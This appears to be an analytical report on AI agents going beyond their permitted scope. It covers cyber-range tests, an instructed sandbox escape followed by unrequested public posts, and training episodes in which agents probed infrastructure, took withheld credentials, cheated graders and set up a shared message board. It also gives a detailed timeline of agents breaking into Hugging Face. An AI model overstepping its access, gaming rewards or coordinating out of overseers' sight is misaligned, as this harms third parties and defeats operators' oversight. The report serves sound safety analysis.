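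AISI took five months to design, build and secure the test, and some coverage compared this with the five-hour run. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) rightly objects that this compares building a test with passing it, which makes the ratio meaningless.

Before any agent ran, experts modelled the likely threats and reviewed the design, roughly as a careful operator would before a deployment, but they still left a usable route. They may have known about some of the weaknesses, because AISI had turned off one Windows protection that didn't work well in the simulation and the software lacked the latest updates. But nobody had meant to leave a complete path to the research systems, and two models repeatedly found one.

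### The setup error

A misconfigured router in the range also let the agents reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. They still lacked login credentials, but AISI says they in effect started from "assumed compromise", as if an intruder already had a foothold. The next version of the range will separately test agents starting outside the network and agents starting from a foothold inside it.

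The result therefore overstates how well agents can break in from outside. This matters less for an operator whose agent is already inside the network, since that agent starts with a foothold and often with credentials.

The reviewed design presumably did not include the extra path, because the error was in a router's configuration and not in the plan. An inventory based on design documents would therefore have missed it. An agent could have found the path by sending traffic through the actual network, and operators could do the same by testing from the agent's starting point.

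### A network with nobody watching

Zero Energy had automated protection but no security team to investigate alerts or shut the agents out, so it provides no evidence on whether they could have avoided detection for 15 hours. Bejtlich's argument that a defender needs to notice only one sign of an intruder could still hold.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives that argument some support. It compares the model with GPT-5.6 Sol on the testing company's own exercises. GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% in simulated network attacks, up from Sol's 94%, and 100% in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, up from 85%. In evasion, which presumably measures avoiding detection, it scored 52%, against Sol's 51%. If these results are typical, agents are improving faster at breaking in than at hiding it.

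Irregular also recorded no successes against fully hardened targets, whereas AISI reports that the same model compromised a hardened network every time. The two organisations may mean different things by "hardened", and AISI's setup error will have helped the model. The older model's results also varied widely by test, as GPT-5.6 Sol scored 94% on Irregular's network attacks and zero on Zero Energy. A single percentage for "network intrusion" is of little use to an operator without a description of the network.

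Real networks are harder for an agent than the Zero Energy range in some ways and easier in others. They are usually larger, so an agent has more to search, and most use cloud services, which the range lacked. But unlike Zero Energy, they also have staff who make mistakes, and years of old accounts and half-retired systems, where an operator would expect to find most of its forgotten credentials.

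AISI describes the result as a lower bound on what the models can do, because larger budgets, better harnesses or human help might improve it. But AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, and its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that the results don't reflect how the models perform with those safeguards in place, as in public use.

### Mythos Preview's instructed escape

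The sandbox in SandboxEscapeBench is designed to be escaped. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, a document describing the model and its safety tests, reports an escape from a sandbox that was supposed to be secure.

Anthropic had told an earlier version of the model to get around the sandbox's network restrictions and contact a researcher, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1613*. The model gained broader internet access, and the researcher learned of its success when it sent an unexpected email. Futurism reports that the model then went beyond its instructions and posted details of what it had done on several obscure but public websites.

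The escape was more limited than press accounts of a model breaking free of its developer suggested. The sandbox was separate from the computers running the model, according to a footnote from the card reproduced in the online post *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*. The model showed no ability to reach Anthropic's internal systems or its own weights, the numbers that make up the model and that it would need to run independently.

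As in the OpenClaw experiment, the operator found out because it had asked the agent to report back.

The public posts are harder to classify than the escape. Anthropic asked for the escape, so it is evidence of ability, but nobody asked for the posts. They suggest that an agent with permission to do one unusual thing may treat it as permission to do other unusual things. One incident with an early version of a model can't show how common this is.

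### Ability under instruction

In nearly all of these tests, researchers told the agent to break in. The instructions in SandboxEscapeBench also state that the agent is assisting an ethical security company and may do anything necessary to complete the challenge. An agent doing ordinary work, such as repairing a billing program, has no such permission and no assurance that a way out exists.

The scores also reflect how often a model refused or stopped early, as well as its ability. GPT-5.2 succeeded in 27% of its attempts, well below the older GPT-5. Marchand and colleagues suggest that changes in training may have weakened its skills as an agent. But GPT-5.2 also produced what looked like a refusal in about 46% of its attempts, often offering to continue only if it received authorisation, and it stopped before exhausting its budget in 92% of its failures. The older Claude models almost never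 refused, and continued until their tokens ran out.

So an operator shouldn't treat GPT-5.2's 27% as a limit on what it could reach, because some of the failures reflect reluctance that a different prompt or further training might remove. Mythos Preview can escape from every kind of weak container in the benchmark when told to, but that result doesn't show whether it would look for a way out while doing another task.

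The accidental shortcuts are a little closer to ordinary behaviour. Nobody told the models to try default credentials or to exploit an easier flaw than the intended one. They did so because it got them to the goal. A coding agent that can't reach a file it needs also has a goal and an obstacle, although it has no instruction to break anything. Whether it looks for another route or asks the operator for access depends on its tendencies.

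## Exploration during ordinary tasks in training and testing logs

Agents also explore without being told to, and OpenAI and Anthropic have described many such episodes since 2024. In most of them, the agent started exploring because something it needed was missing or broken.

### A broken exercise in 2024

OpenAI's 2024 system card for its o1 models describes an early case involving o1-preview, one of the company's first models trained to reason at length before answering. Testers gave a capture-the-flag exercise to a version of the model that lacked its final safety training. The model had to break into software running in another container, but a bug in OpenAI's test system prevented that container from starting.

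The model couldn't connect to its target, suspected a network fault and scanned the network. It didn't find the target, but it found a control interface for the host machine's container software, which a misconfiguration had left open. It used this interface to locate the broken container and briefly tried to repair it. When that failed, it started a modified copy of the exercise that gave it the flag.

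The model was not especially good at hacking. Given twelve attempts at each challenge, models of about its ability solved 43% of high-school-level challenges and no university-level ones. OpenAI rated the cyber risk from o1-preview as low. To find the interface, the model only had to run a scan and keep trying after its first plan failed.

OpenAI called the behaviour benign, since such troubleshooting is part of a system administrator's job. It also saw elements of power seeking, because the model gathered more resources when its goal proved impossible and used them in an unexpected way. Both descriptions seem right, because an engineer hired to fix the exercise would have done much the same thing, while a student taking it as an exam would have failed for cheating. OpenAI's prompt presumably didn't make clear which role the model had.

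The misconfiguration did little harm because OpenAI didn't rely on the container boundary for security. But the open interface gave access that OpenAI had not meant to grant, and a model found it while trying to complete its task.

### Training tasks in May 2026

By 2026, agents were doing similar things during training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a grader scores the result, and training makes the behaviour behind high scores more likely. Each attempt is called an episode. OpenAI's August 2026 technical report on the Hugging Face intrusion describes several episodes from that May in which agents couldn't complete their tasks as set.

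On 8 May, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, but it had no internet access. OpenAI hadn't intended the task to be impossible. After reasoning for a long time, the agent tried to make an internal server fetch outside material for it. The server supplied software packages and was one of the few services the agent could contact. The attempt failed but left a file on the server.

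Four days later, another agent needed a protein database file that it couldn't access. It reasoned that agents in other environments might have the file, so it left a note on the package server asking for it. On 13 May, a third agent needed the same file. After its web searches failed, it guessed that the exercise had come from Hugging Face and tried to find the file there, using a user's credential that had already leaked publicly.

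Also on 13 May, other agents probing the package server found notes like these and began adding their own. The server gradually became a message board. According to OpenAI, the agents could do this without exploiting a software flaw because OpenAI had given them all the same credential for downloading packages.

OpenAI could have listed that credential correctly in an inventory and still not realised that it connected agents working on separate tasks. The agents were also enlarging R themselves by leaving notes that other agents could find, whereas only staff changed R in the billing program example.

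By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in the package server to reach the internet, partly using information from the message board. Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using the board and some instances of disallowed internet access. That was about two weeks after the first note and 18 days after the first attempt on the server, and it didn't prevent the intrusion in July.

Another training task in the report, unrelated to security or missing files, required an agent to publish a post on a social media site running on a local machine. The post's "updated" time had to show a particular value, but the site's interface had no way to set it. The agent searched its environment broadly and found that its browser was running with administrator rights. It used those rights to gain full control of the machine and then changed the time.

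This may be the clearest example of an agent discovering something its operator had not mapped. The task was trivial, and nobody had asked the agent to explore. OpenAI found the episode by searching old records of its models' reasoning during the investigation that followed the July intrusion. The browser's excess rights were presumably visible in its configuration, but the agent had a reason to look for them and apparently nobody at OpenAI had one.

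### How a blocked task can teach an agent to search

An agent that can't finish a task as assigned can say so, give up or look for another tool. The search usually finds nothing and goes unrewarded. But if the agent finds a leftover permission and uses it to finish the task, a grader that checks only the result will give it full marks. Training then reinforces every step that led to the result, including the search, so the agent will tend to search more readily the next time something is missing.

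Blocked tasks could have a large effect in training because many training methods run the same task several times and compare each score with the average. Suppose an agent attempts a blocked task 16 times. In 15 attempts it reports the problem and scores 0, and in one it finds a way around the block and scores 1. The average is about 0.06, so the successful search scores about 0.94 above average and each honest report scores slightly below. Training therefore encourages the search and mildly discourages the reports.

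If the task is solvable and all 16 attempts succeed, the average score is 1. An attempt that succeeded through a detour then scores no higher than the others, so training doesn't favour it. A few broken tasks could therefore teach an agent more about searching than many solvable ones. Giving credit for correctly reporting a broken task would remove much of the incentive to search.

The agent in the timestamp episode did receive a positive reward. In another of OpenAI's examples, an agent had to recreate a software library by testing inputs against a hidden copy. It found a way to write files to the place where the hidden copy was stored, copied the library and was rewarded for a perfect match. OpenAI also reports that the rate of "out-of-bounds infrastructure probing" rose during one of the training runs for the model that drove the July intrusion.

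The mechanism predicts this rise, but rewards may not have caused it. OpenAI chose this run because of what the model later did, and a model that is becoming more capable might probe more for reasons other than rewards.

An experiment Anthropic published in August 2026 provides better evidence of cause. Its researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 real training environments where models had cheated or reviewers had found that cheating was possible. They then put the model in simulated scenarios, where another language model made up the result of each action. The trained model was willing to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack simulated systems. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved less.

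The before-and-after comparison makes this fairly convincing. But the model was given a high concentration of flawed tasks, whereas an ordinary training run mixes them with sound ones, so the experiment is a poor measure of how strong the effect normally is.

During a freeze that began in April 2026 and lasted about a month, Anthropic flagged over 10% of the environments in its production mix for problems such as broken tasks, misconfigurations and opportunities to cheat. Staff had been producing environments faster than they could vet them, and human reviewers had wrongly dismissed some automated warnings.

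A later audit of every environment in which models operate a computer through its screen found that around half either encouraged cheating or had accessible ways to cheat. Anthropic describes the audit in the September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Fable 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards. Anthropic had checked these environments earlier, but with older models that weren't capable enough to find some of the ways to cheat, and it hadn't rechecked the older environments after improving its checks.

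An operator can fall behind this way even if the environment doesn't change. Anthropic's checks recorded what a weaker model could find, and a stronger model then found more. But Anthropic says that weaker models find more of these flaws when given much more computing time and suitable instructions, so an operator may be able to anticipate what a stronger agent would find by testing the current one more extensively.

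Some of the flawed tasks opened on a login screen but didn't give the model a password, which rewarded models for guessing common passwords or, in more extreme cases, creating new access keys for themselves. Anthropic then tested its models on login screens in environments that had not shown this problem during training. All the production models tried to obtain credentials in every task, and Mythos 5.1 attempted more serious tampering in about 20% of them.

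Anthropic interprets this as a habit that spread from the flawed tasks to others. That is plausible, but the result was 100% for every model, so it is hard to tell how much those tasks contributed. Training data also includes a lot of text about default passwords, so models might try them anyway. A model trained without the flawed login tasks would have been a useful comparison.

### Unsolved tasks and longer runs

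ExploitGym, the security test behind the July intrusion, gives some idea of how strongly blocked tasks are associated with exploration. In each of its 898 tasks, an agent must develop a working exploit for a known kind of target. Its creators had warned that some tasks might be impossible. OpenAI checked its own results and found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 (22%). Yet those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board.

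At least 97% of the 700 tasks that some model had solved never came up on the board, assuming that the 93% figure counts each task once. Even if all 198 unsolved tasks came up, they would be 93% of about 213 tasks, which leaves at most 15 solved ones.

An unsolved task may still be solvable, and an agent working on one usually can't tell whether it is. The comparison also doesn't separate a task's difficulty from the time an agent spends on it. An agent that solves its task can stop, while one that is stuck may spend hours in the same environment and so has more chances to come across the board.

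Time probably matters by itself. OpenAI gave agents different amounts of reasoning, some far beyond what its public products allow, and found that those allowed to work longer were more likely to probe the sandbox and join the board. The models rarely gave up and often turned to more out-of-bounds methods as they went on.

Zhang and colleagues found almost no effect from reasoning effort, but the two results may be compatible. In their tasks, a forbidden action was already available, so an agent needed little time to find it. The ExploitGym agents first had to find a way around the obstacle, and a longer run gives an agent more chances to do that.

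The ExploitGym results are good evidence that being stuck leads agents to explore more. But the tasks involve hacking, and OpenAI ran them without the usual safeguards, so the results only weakly indicate how much an agent would explore while editing a spreadsheet.

### Credential searches in everyday work

Anthropic employees used Claude Mythos Preview for coding and other work before the company announced it. The model's system card reports that earlier versions sometimes searched the available resources for a Slack or GitHub login when they lacked one. In several cases, they read the memory of other running programs and obtained credentials that Anthropic had deliberately withheld. They occasionally tried to get around an obstacle after the harness had explicitly warned them not to.

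Automated monitoring found attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions (individual model outputs). These attempts were most common when the model lacked the access it needed for its task, or when a bug or outage stopped it from continuing. The pattern was the same in OpenAI's training tasks, but these attempts occurred during real office work and at a much lower rate.

Anthropic also used a model to review several hundred thousand transcripts from Mythos Preview's training. The table shows the main rates from that review and figures for later models. The rows on cheating cover cases where the model under review looked for answers or hidden tests outside the task's materials.

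| Model and setting | What reviewers or monitors counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, training | Attempts to bypass network restrictions | About 0.05% of episodes |
| Mythos Preview, training | Successful bypasses | About 0.01% of episodes |
| Mythos Preview, training | Gaining extra access when blocked | About 0.2% of episodes |
| Mythos Preview, mostly earlier versions, internal use | Attempts to get around restrictions, including credential searches | Under 0.01% of completions |
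| Opus 5, internal use | Attempts to get around safety filters or network restrictions, or to access a service illegitimately | Under 0.01% of completions |
| Mythos 5.1, training, older environments | Using or seeking credentials it should not have | No episodes flagged |
| Mythos 5.1, training, all environments | Using or seeking credentials it should not have | 0.43% of episodes |
| Mythos 5.1 and recent models, training, shared environments | Attempts to cheat | About 20% to 28% of episodes |
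| Mythos 5.1, training, coding environments | Cheating that earned a reward | About 0.06% of episodes |

The figures for Opus 5 come from Anthropic's July 2026 system card, which describes the model's rate as comparable to that of Mythos 5, another recent model.

The rates range from zero to 28%, mostly because they measure different things in different settings. For credentials, the same classifier run on the same model, Mythos 5.1, flagged nothing in the older environments but about one episode in 230 across the full training mix, which includes newer environments. The login-screen tasks may account for part of the difference. To predict how often an agent will look for credentials, an operator therefore needs to know the agent's tasks as well as the model.

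A rate of 0.01% per completion may be much higher per task, because a long task can involve hundreds of completions. If each task takes 200 completions and each completion has an independent 0.01% chance of including an attempt, about 2% of tasks will include at least one. The true figure is probably lower, since the published rate is an upper limit and attempts are likely to cluster in the same few tasks, but it could still be well above one task in 10,000.

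About a fifth of the attempted network bypasses in Mythos Preview's training succeeded. In every case that Anthropic observed, the model used the access only to complete its task, for example by downloading data that gave it a shortcut. Instructions against such behavior didn't always work. Qu and colleagues got more encouraging results when they stated the scope in Claude Code's prompt.

Anthropic didn't know how risky the earlier versions of the model were when it first deployed them internally. It had held the model back for 24 hours of alignment testing, but those tests missed the most worrying behaviour, which emerged only later in monitored use. Anthropic says this behaviour occurs in long sessions on networked computers, which are hard to reproduce in automated tests. In hindsight, there were already signs in training, where the model had a habit of gaining extra access when blocked.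 Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) connects that habit with similar behaviour in deployment.

The company also concluded that the earlier versions were riskier mainly because they were more capable and did more autonomous work, not because they were more inclined to misbehave. On tests that separate a model's decisions from its abilities, they looked safer than the older Opus 4.6. With the same tendency, a model that searches better can evidently discover much more.

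### Tests with no permitted solution

Because blocked tasks are rare in ordinary logs, developers have begun to create them deliberately. After models attacked real systems during its cybersecurity tests, Anthropic built a capture-the-flag task whose only solution was outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is cautious about the lower figure. The newer models acted harmfully only after stating that the environment was simulated, which was true in this case.

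OpenAI ran a similar test after the July intrusion. It reports that, when given a difficult or impossible task without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 0% of the time.

This is a large improvement, and it suggests that more capable models don't inevitably search beyond the scope, since GPT-6 Astra is much better at hacking than the other model. But a developer that has just had a serious incident will train against that kind of incident, and the model may generalise less well to other kinds. A few days after releasing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a note cautioning that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings. The note also mentions the models' awareness of being tested as a limitation.

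The same system card also compares the models on tasks closer to everyday work. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. The flags cover more than exploration, so they don't measure how often either model searched without being asked. Still, halving the flags is a much smaller change than going from 48% to zero, and it may better indicate what an operator would notice when switching models.

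The harness can matter as much as the model. According to OpenAI, using ChatGPT's system prompt and harness can reduce the tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. Qu and colleagues also found large differences between harnesses. Rates from bare models in training or testing can therefore greatly overstate what the same models do in a finished product.

Zhang and colleagues' overall rate is more comparable to the results of these tests than to the monitoring figures, since their tasks also tempted agents to overstep. Rates of tens of percent in such situations and under 0.01% of completions at work can both be accurate, because the tests measure what agents do when tempted or stuck, while monitoring measures how often that happens at work.

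### Competent work or overreach

Much exploration is part of doing a task well. When a program fails, a good engineer checks the network, reads the settings and looks for another copy of a missing file. OpenAI acknowledges that people often want an intelligent agent to find hidden shortcuts, which makes it difficult to separate acceptable shortcuts from cheating in training. Most of the cheating it found was looking up answers on public websites or in a project's version history, and an agent that never looked in such places would be worse at many legitimate jobs.

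Anthropic likewise cautions that whether it is bad for an agent to try to find answers outside the task's own material depends heavily on context, so the 20% to 28% of episodes in the table are not necessarily all misconduct.

The same system card describes a borderline case. An outside partner was testing Fable 5.1 in a sandbox that let the model send code to a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. In one of thousands of trials, the model used the compiler to read files outside the sandbox. Anthropic considered this minor because the model hid nothing, changed nothing outside the test and didn't seem to be hunting for weaknesses. The partner then searched its older logs and found that the previous model, Fable 5, had done the same thing unnoticed.

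It is harder to believe that a model doesn't know it is crossing a boundary when it takes a password from another program's memory, particularly after a warning. Anthropic examined the internal activity of Mythos Preview during several unwanted actions and often found patterns associated with rule violation and security risk, even when the model's written reasoning didn't mention them. These patterns are hard to interpret, but they suggest that the model was sometimes aware of the boundary.

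Published examples also give a misleading impression of how often this behavior occurs. OpenAI reviewed millions of transcripts and described a handful, chosen because they were relevant to a serious incident. The timestamp episode shows that an agent can go from a trivial task to full control of a machine, but not how often this happens. Anthropic observed a few dozen significant incidents during its heavy internal use of Mythos Preview, and a later scan of about 481 million transcripts found no attacks on outside systems as severe as those Anthropic already knew about.

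The rates have the opposite problem. Like Qu and colleagues' overeager rates, they miss discovery that breaks no rule. Anthropic's credential classifier flags only clear-cut cases of using or seeking a credential, so it probably won't count an agent that opens a settings file for a good reason and ignores an old password in it. If that agent gets stuck an hour later, the password may still be in its context.

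A single average rate of exploration isn't very informative for an operator. Suppose that 2% of an agent's tasks are blocked, and that it looks for unauthorised access in 5% of those and in none of the others. That is one task in a thousand, which a small company might not notice for weeks. If an outage or an expired password then blocks half of the agent's tasks for a day, the rate that day rises to one in 40, even though neither the agent nor its permissions has changed.

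## OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face: what was found and when it was noticed

OpenAI and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, have both published timelines of the July 2026 intrusion, so readers can compare what OpenAI's agents had reached at each point with what each company knew.

OpenAI operated the agents and never meant them to touch Hugging Face's internal systems, which became part of R only when the agents found a way in. Hugging Face's detection delay therefore measures how quickly a company noticed an intruder, and only OpenAI's measures how quickly an operator noticed what its own agents were doing.

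OpenAI's account comes mainly from its August technical report. Hugging Face published a forensic timeline, and *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the timeline's summary. A third account, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), covers the agents' messages and reasoning. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

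### The two timelines

| Date in 2026 (UTC) | What the agents did | What the companies knew |
|---|---|---|
| 26 June | Gained administrator access to OpenAI's package server | |
| 27 June | Scanned OpenAI's research network | OpenAI traced an alert to ExploitGym and let the run continue |
| 4–6 July | Overloaded the package server | OpenAI found the administrator access, rebuilt the server and fixed some weaknesses |
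| 8 July, 00:06 | Reached the internet through the rebuilt server | |
| 10 July, 09:41 | Shared working Hugging Face credentials that they had found in public | |
| 11 July, 04:38 | Obtained files from a Hugging Face production machine | Hugging Face's security tools produced signals that nobody connected in time |
| 11 July, 16:07 | Ran a first command on a production machine | |
| 12 July | Had administrative access across several groups of machines | |
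| 13 July, 14:14 | Took their last recorded action | Hugging Face had cut off their access |
| 16 July | | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| 19 July, 12:03 | Were attacking OpenAI's own research systems | An alert started OpenAI's investigation |
| 20 July | | The two companies realised that they were investigating the same agents |

Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions that the agents took from 9 to 13 July. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a summary by an IT firm, dates 7,677 of them (44%) to 11 July. Most of the actions failed, according to Fortune (2026).

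Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents used a shared message board between 8 and 13 July, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Around 95% ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and didn't intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

### From the package server to Hugging Face

OpenAI's sandboxes for ExploitGym had no direct internet connection, but the package server that agents had misused in May could download software from the internet. On 26 June, agents used a previously unknown flaw to turn their shared credential for this server into administrator access.

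The rebuilt server came online early on 6 July, and agents were using it to reach an outside website less than two days later. OpenAI had paused its cyber tests for much of that time. The earliest run that Wijk and colleagues examined began at about 21:00 on 7 July, three hours before the first outside connection. They examined only agents that later used the message board, so other runs may have started sooner, but the search seems to have taken hours rather than days.

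On 10 July, an agent found credentials belonging to Hugging Face users in a public dataset. OpenAI counts 14 working credentials, whereas Wijk and colleagues mention two. These credentials let the agents upload datasets, which Hugging Face's processing service opened on the production machines that serve its customers. A malicious dataset caused the service to return files from one of these machines, including credentials for Hugging Face's internal systems. Those credentials were on the message board 26 minutes later.

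The agents first ran a command on a production machine eleven and a half hours later. OpenAI says they then went from one machine to administrative access across several clusters (groups of machines managed together) in under 13 hours. noze dates the decisive step to 22:43 that evening, about six and a half hours after the first command. OpenAI's longer figure probably runs until the early hours of 12 July, when the agents showed they could also make changes in other clusters.

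This step depended on a shared account that had full administrator rights because of a setup mistake. noze describes the mistake as years old. If so, Hugging Face had years to find it before the agents did, on their first day inside. Nothing suggests that Hugging Face had been looking for it, so this isn't a fair comparison of speed, but people rarely search carefully for forgotten permissions until they want to use them.

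The agents also mapped their own permissions. Fortune quotes Adrien Carreira, who co-wrote Hugging Face's timeline, as saying that every destructive request to the cloud service used a setting that simulates an action without performing it. These simulations can show an agent what it has permission to destroy.

By the end, the agents had run code on 41 production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. The damage to customers was much smaller than this access would have allowed. Hugging Face found that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets apparently connected with ExploitGym and a similar test called CyberGym.

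### Warnings before the intrusion

OpenAI's systems detected the agents long before they reached Hugging Face. The alert on 27 June was for a port sweep, in which a program tries many network connections to see which services respond. It came less than 28 hours after the agents gained administrator access to the package server. Staff traced the sweep to an ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using the package server as a message board and as a way to reach other machines. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

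The detection was quick, but very little action followed. The agents kept their administrator access for another week, and OpenAI discovered it only because the agents' traffic brought the server down. A port sweep probably looked less alarming than usual because it came from a test of hacking ability. Bejtlich's argument that a defender needs only one sign of an intruder holds only if whoever sees the sign recognises it as one.

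After the outage, responders removed the shared credential from new runs, blocked the flaw that had given the agents administrator access and restricted requests to the server. They also rebuilt the server, which incidentally wiped the message board. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the leaders of the July response didn't know how significant the agents' communication was, although another team had seen some of it in late May.

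So it is hard to say what was in OpenAI's inventory on 5 July. Some employees knew that agents could exchange messages through the package server, but those deciding whether the environment was safe to use again apparently did not take this into account. M(t) can therefore differ between teams in the same company. The detection delay for the message board is two weeks if counted until the first employee noticed it, but 69 days, from 12 May to 20 July, if counted until OpenAI acted to shut it down.

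OpenAI later found that an agent first wrote a file to the server on 20 April, more than a month before any team is known to have noticed the board.

### How the companies made the connection

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, says the intrusion spread over a weekend and was detected "earlier this week" by an AI-assisted system that looks for connections between security signals. According to noze, several tools had already produced signals during the attack, but Hugging Face's system didn't raise their severity as it should have. Both accounts can be right if the system connected the signals only near the end of the attack.

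Hugging Face has since improved its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests the weekend contributed to the delay.

Once Hugging Face knew about the intrusion, it used AI agents to reconstruct what had happened, which took hours instead of the usual days. It first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked requests containing real attack material, so it ran an open-weight model on its own machines. Without a suitable model, the company would have learned much more slowly which credentials the intruding agents had taken.

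OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether the intrusion had affected its data. Neither company yet knew that OpenAI's agents had carried out the attack. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates this contact to 16 July, based on OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference.

The alert on 19 July was about agents breaking into OpenAI's own research infrastructure, which OpenAI describes as separate from the events that led to the Hugging Face intrusion. While investigating, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored on an outside service. They asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials and learned that it had already cancelled two of them in response to the intrusion into its own systems.

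In its first public statement on the incident, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* cites a Reuters report in which sources said that OpenAI had no idea what had happened until after the attack was over. The two accounts are compatible, but the second is more informative about detection. OpenAI's alert was internal, but it came six days after Hugging Face had shut the agents out, and OpenAI needed information from Hugging Face to connect the two cases. If the agents had left OpenAI's infrastructure alone after 13 July, OpenAI might have taken much longer to find out.

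### Detection delays

| Starting point | End point | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Administrator access to the package server, 26 June | OpenAI's port-sweep alert, 27 June | Under 28 hours |
| Administrator access to the package server, 26 June | OpenAI opened a security incident, 5 July | 9 days |
| Internet access through the rebuilt server, 8 July | OpenAI's alert, 19 July | 11.5 days |
| First files from a Hugging Face production machine, 11 July | Hugging Face detected the intrusion, probably on 13 July | About 43 to 58 hours |
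| First files from a Hugging Face production machine, 11 July | OpenAI linked the intrusion to its agents, 20 July | About 9 days |

The range for Hugging Face assumes that "earlier this week" means Monday 13 July, sometime before the agents' last recorded action. *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* quotes the company as saying that the agents were inside for roughly two and a half days.

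Accounts differ on several other dates. Hugging Face's reconstruction begins on 9 July, while OpenAI dates the first internet access to 8 July. ITPro puts the agents' escape between 11 and 13 July, which is when they were inside Hugging Face. Those dates would shorten OpenAI's 11.5-day delay to about a week. OpenAI's summary lists the rebuilt package server under 8 July, but according to the technical report it came online at 01:16 on 6 July.

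The sources also differ on when the new message board started. OpenAI gives 16:01 on 8 July, and Wijk and colleagues give about 23:00. The investigators say the agent that started the board had experimented with the server for seven hours before leaving its first message, so the earlier time is probably when those experiments began.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion much sooner than OpenAI noticed its agents' internet access. But Hugging Face was protecting a live service, while OpenAI was running tests in a research environment. OpenAI acknowledges that it had focused its monitoring of models' written reasoning on employees' use of coding agents and not on research runs, which is where the agents did their most dangerous work.

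OpenAI began shutting down the ExploitGym runs about five and a half hours after the alert on 19 July. Within the first three hours, agents had read 956 secrets from a store of passwords and keys, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. They then gained full control of a machine and a cluster. An operator that measures only the time to an alert will miss the access that agents gain while staff work out what the alert means.

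### Indirect paths through shared services

OpenAI was right that the ExploitGym sandboxes had no direct internet connection, but it missed the indirect one through the package server. An agent that can send requests to a server with internet access may be able to reach the internet by getting the server to pass them on. This is the confused deputy problem, with the package server as the trusted program.

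OpenAI knew that the agents could contact the server and that the server had an internet connection, although no inventory could have listed the unknown flaws. If OpenAI had traced connections through every shared service, as Miller and Shapiro do with permissions, it would have marked the internet as "maybe" reachable from every sandbox. That answer would have been correct in May, June and July, even though the agents used different flaws each time.

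Hugging Face had a similar problem. Users couldn't read the credentials on its production machines, but the dataset-processing service ran on those machines and opened files that users supplied. Both companies had a service that accepted requests from people or programs that shouldn't be fully trusted and acted on them with much broader access than the requesters had. An agent could therefore use that access without either company directly giving it excessive permissions.

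Outside OpenAI, the agents continued to use other parties' services. They worked from a sandbox that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left exposed, though Modal's own platform remained secure. They also passed data through text-sharing sites, a screenshot service and public datasets on Hugging Face itself. As noze points out, these services have good reputations, so traffic to them doesn't set off alarms for suspicious addresses.

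An audit of OpenAI's accounts would not have found the credentials from 10 July, because they belonged to strangers who had exposed them by mistake. Once an agent can reach the open internet, R includes anything that other people have left unprotected there. OpenAI can't list all of that, but it could have listed the connection that gave the agent access to the internet.

OpenAI has since prohibited indirect as well as direct internet access for its high-risk runs, except through a restricted service that supplies stored web content. It has also added a second layer of network controls outside the sandbox. These measures are more reliable than fixing flaws in the package server one at a time, which had kept the agents offline for less than two days.

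### Discoveries shared between agents

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of ExploitGym agents and meant each one to work alone, but its environment also contained paths between them. When an agent works alone, only that agent can use what it discovers, and the discovery is lost when its run ends. A shared message board lets every agent use what any of them has found, so D(t) becomes the combined discoveries of the whole group.

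A large group of agents can be likely to find something that any one of them would probably miss. Suppose each agent has a 0.1% chance of finding an obscure path. If 1,200 agents search independently, there is about a 70% chance that at least one finds it, and the others can then learn the path from its message. An operator who tests a single agent once will almost certainly conclude that the path is safe.

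In the Hugging Face attack, one agent found the credentials on 10 July and the first way to extract files the next morning. Another agent reproduced the technique and posted it. According to Wijk and colleagues, the share of active agents taking part in the attack then rose from about 20% to over 90%. Hundreds of agents gave up other projects to join in. Some specialised in particular parts of Hugging Face's systems, while others assigned the work.

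The board also let discoveries outlast the agents that made them. The agent that started the board on 8 July later sent its notes to another agent with the same task and a much larger budget, and that agent then directed the work of hundreds of others. On 19 July, agents running a different OpenAI model found keys and code that earlier agents had left on the package server, and used them to regain administrator access.

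OpenAI's rebuild on 6 July deleted the earlier messages, but not anything the research model had learned in training. OpenAI notes that this model had been in training while the first board and the accidental internet access were available. When its agents could no longer leave notes in files, they put messages in folder names. Removing the shared credential didn't prevent this, because creating a folder on the rebuilt server didn't require a login.

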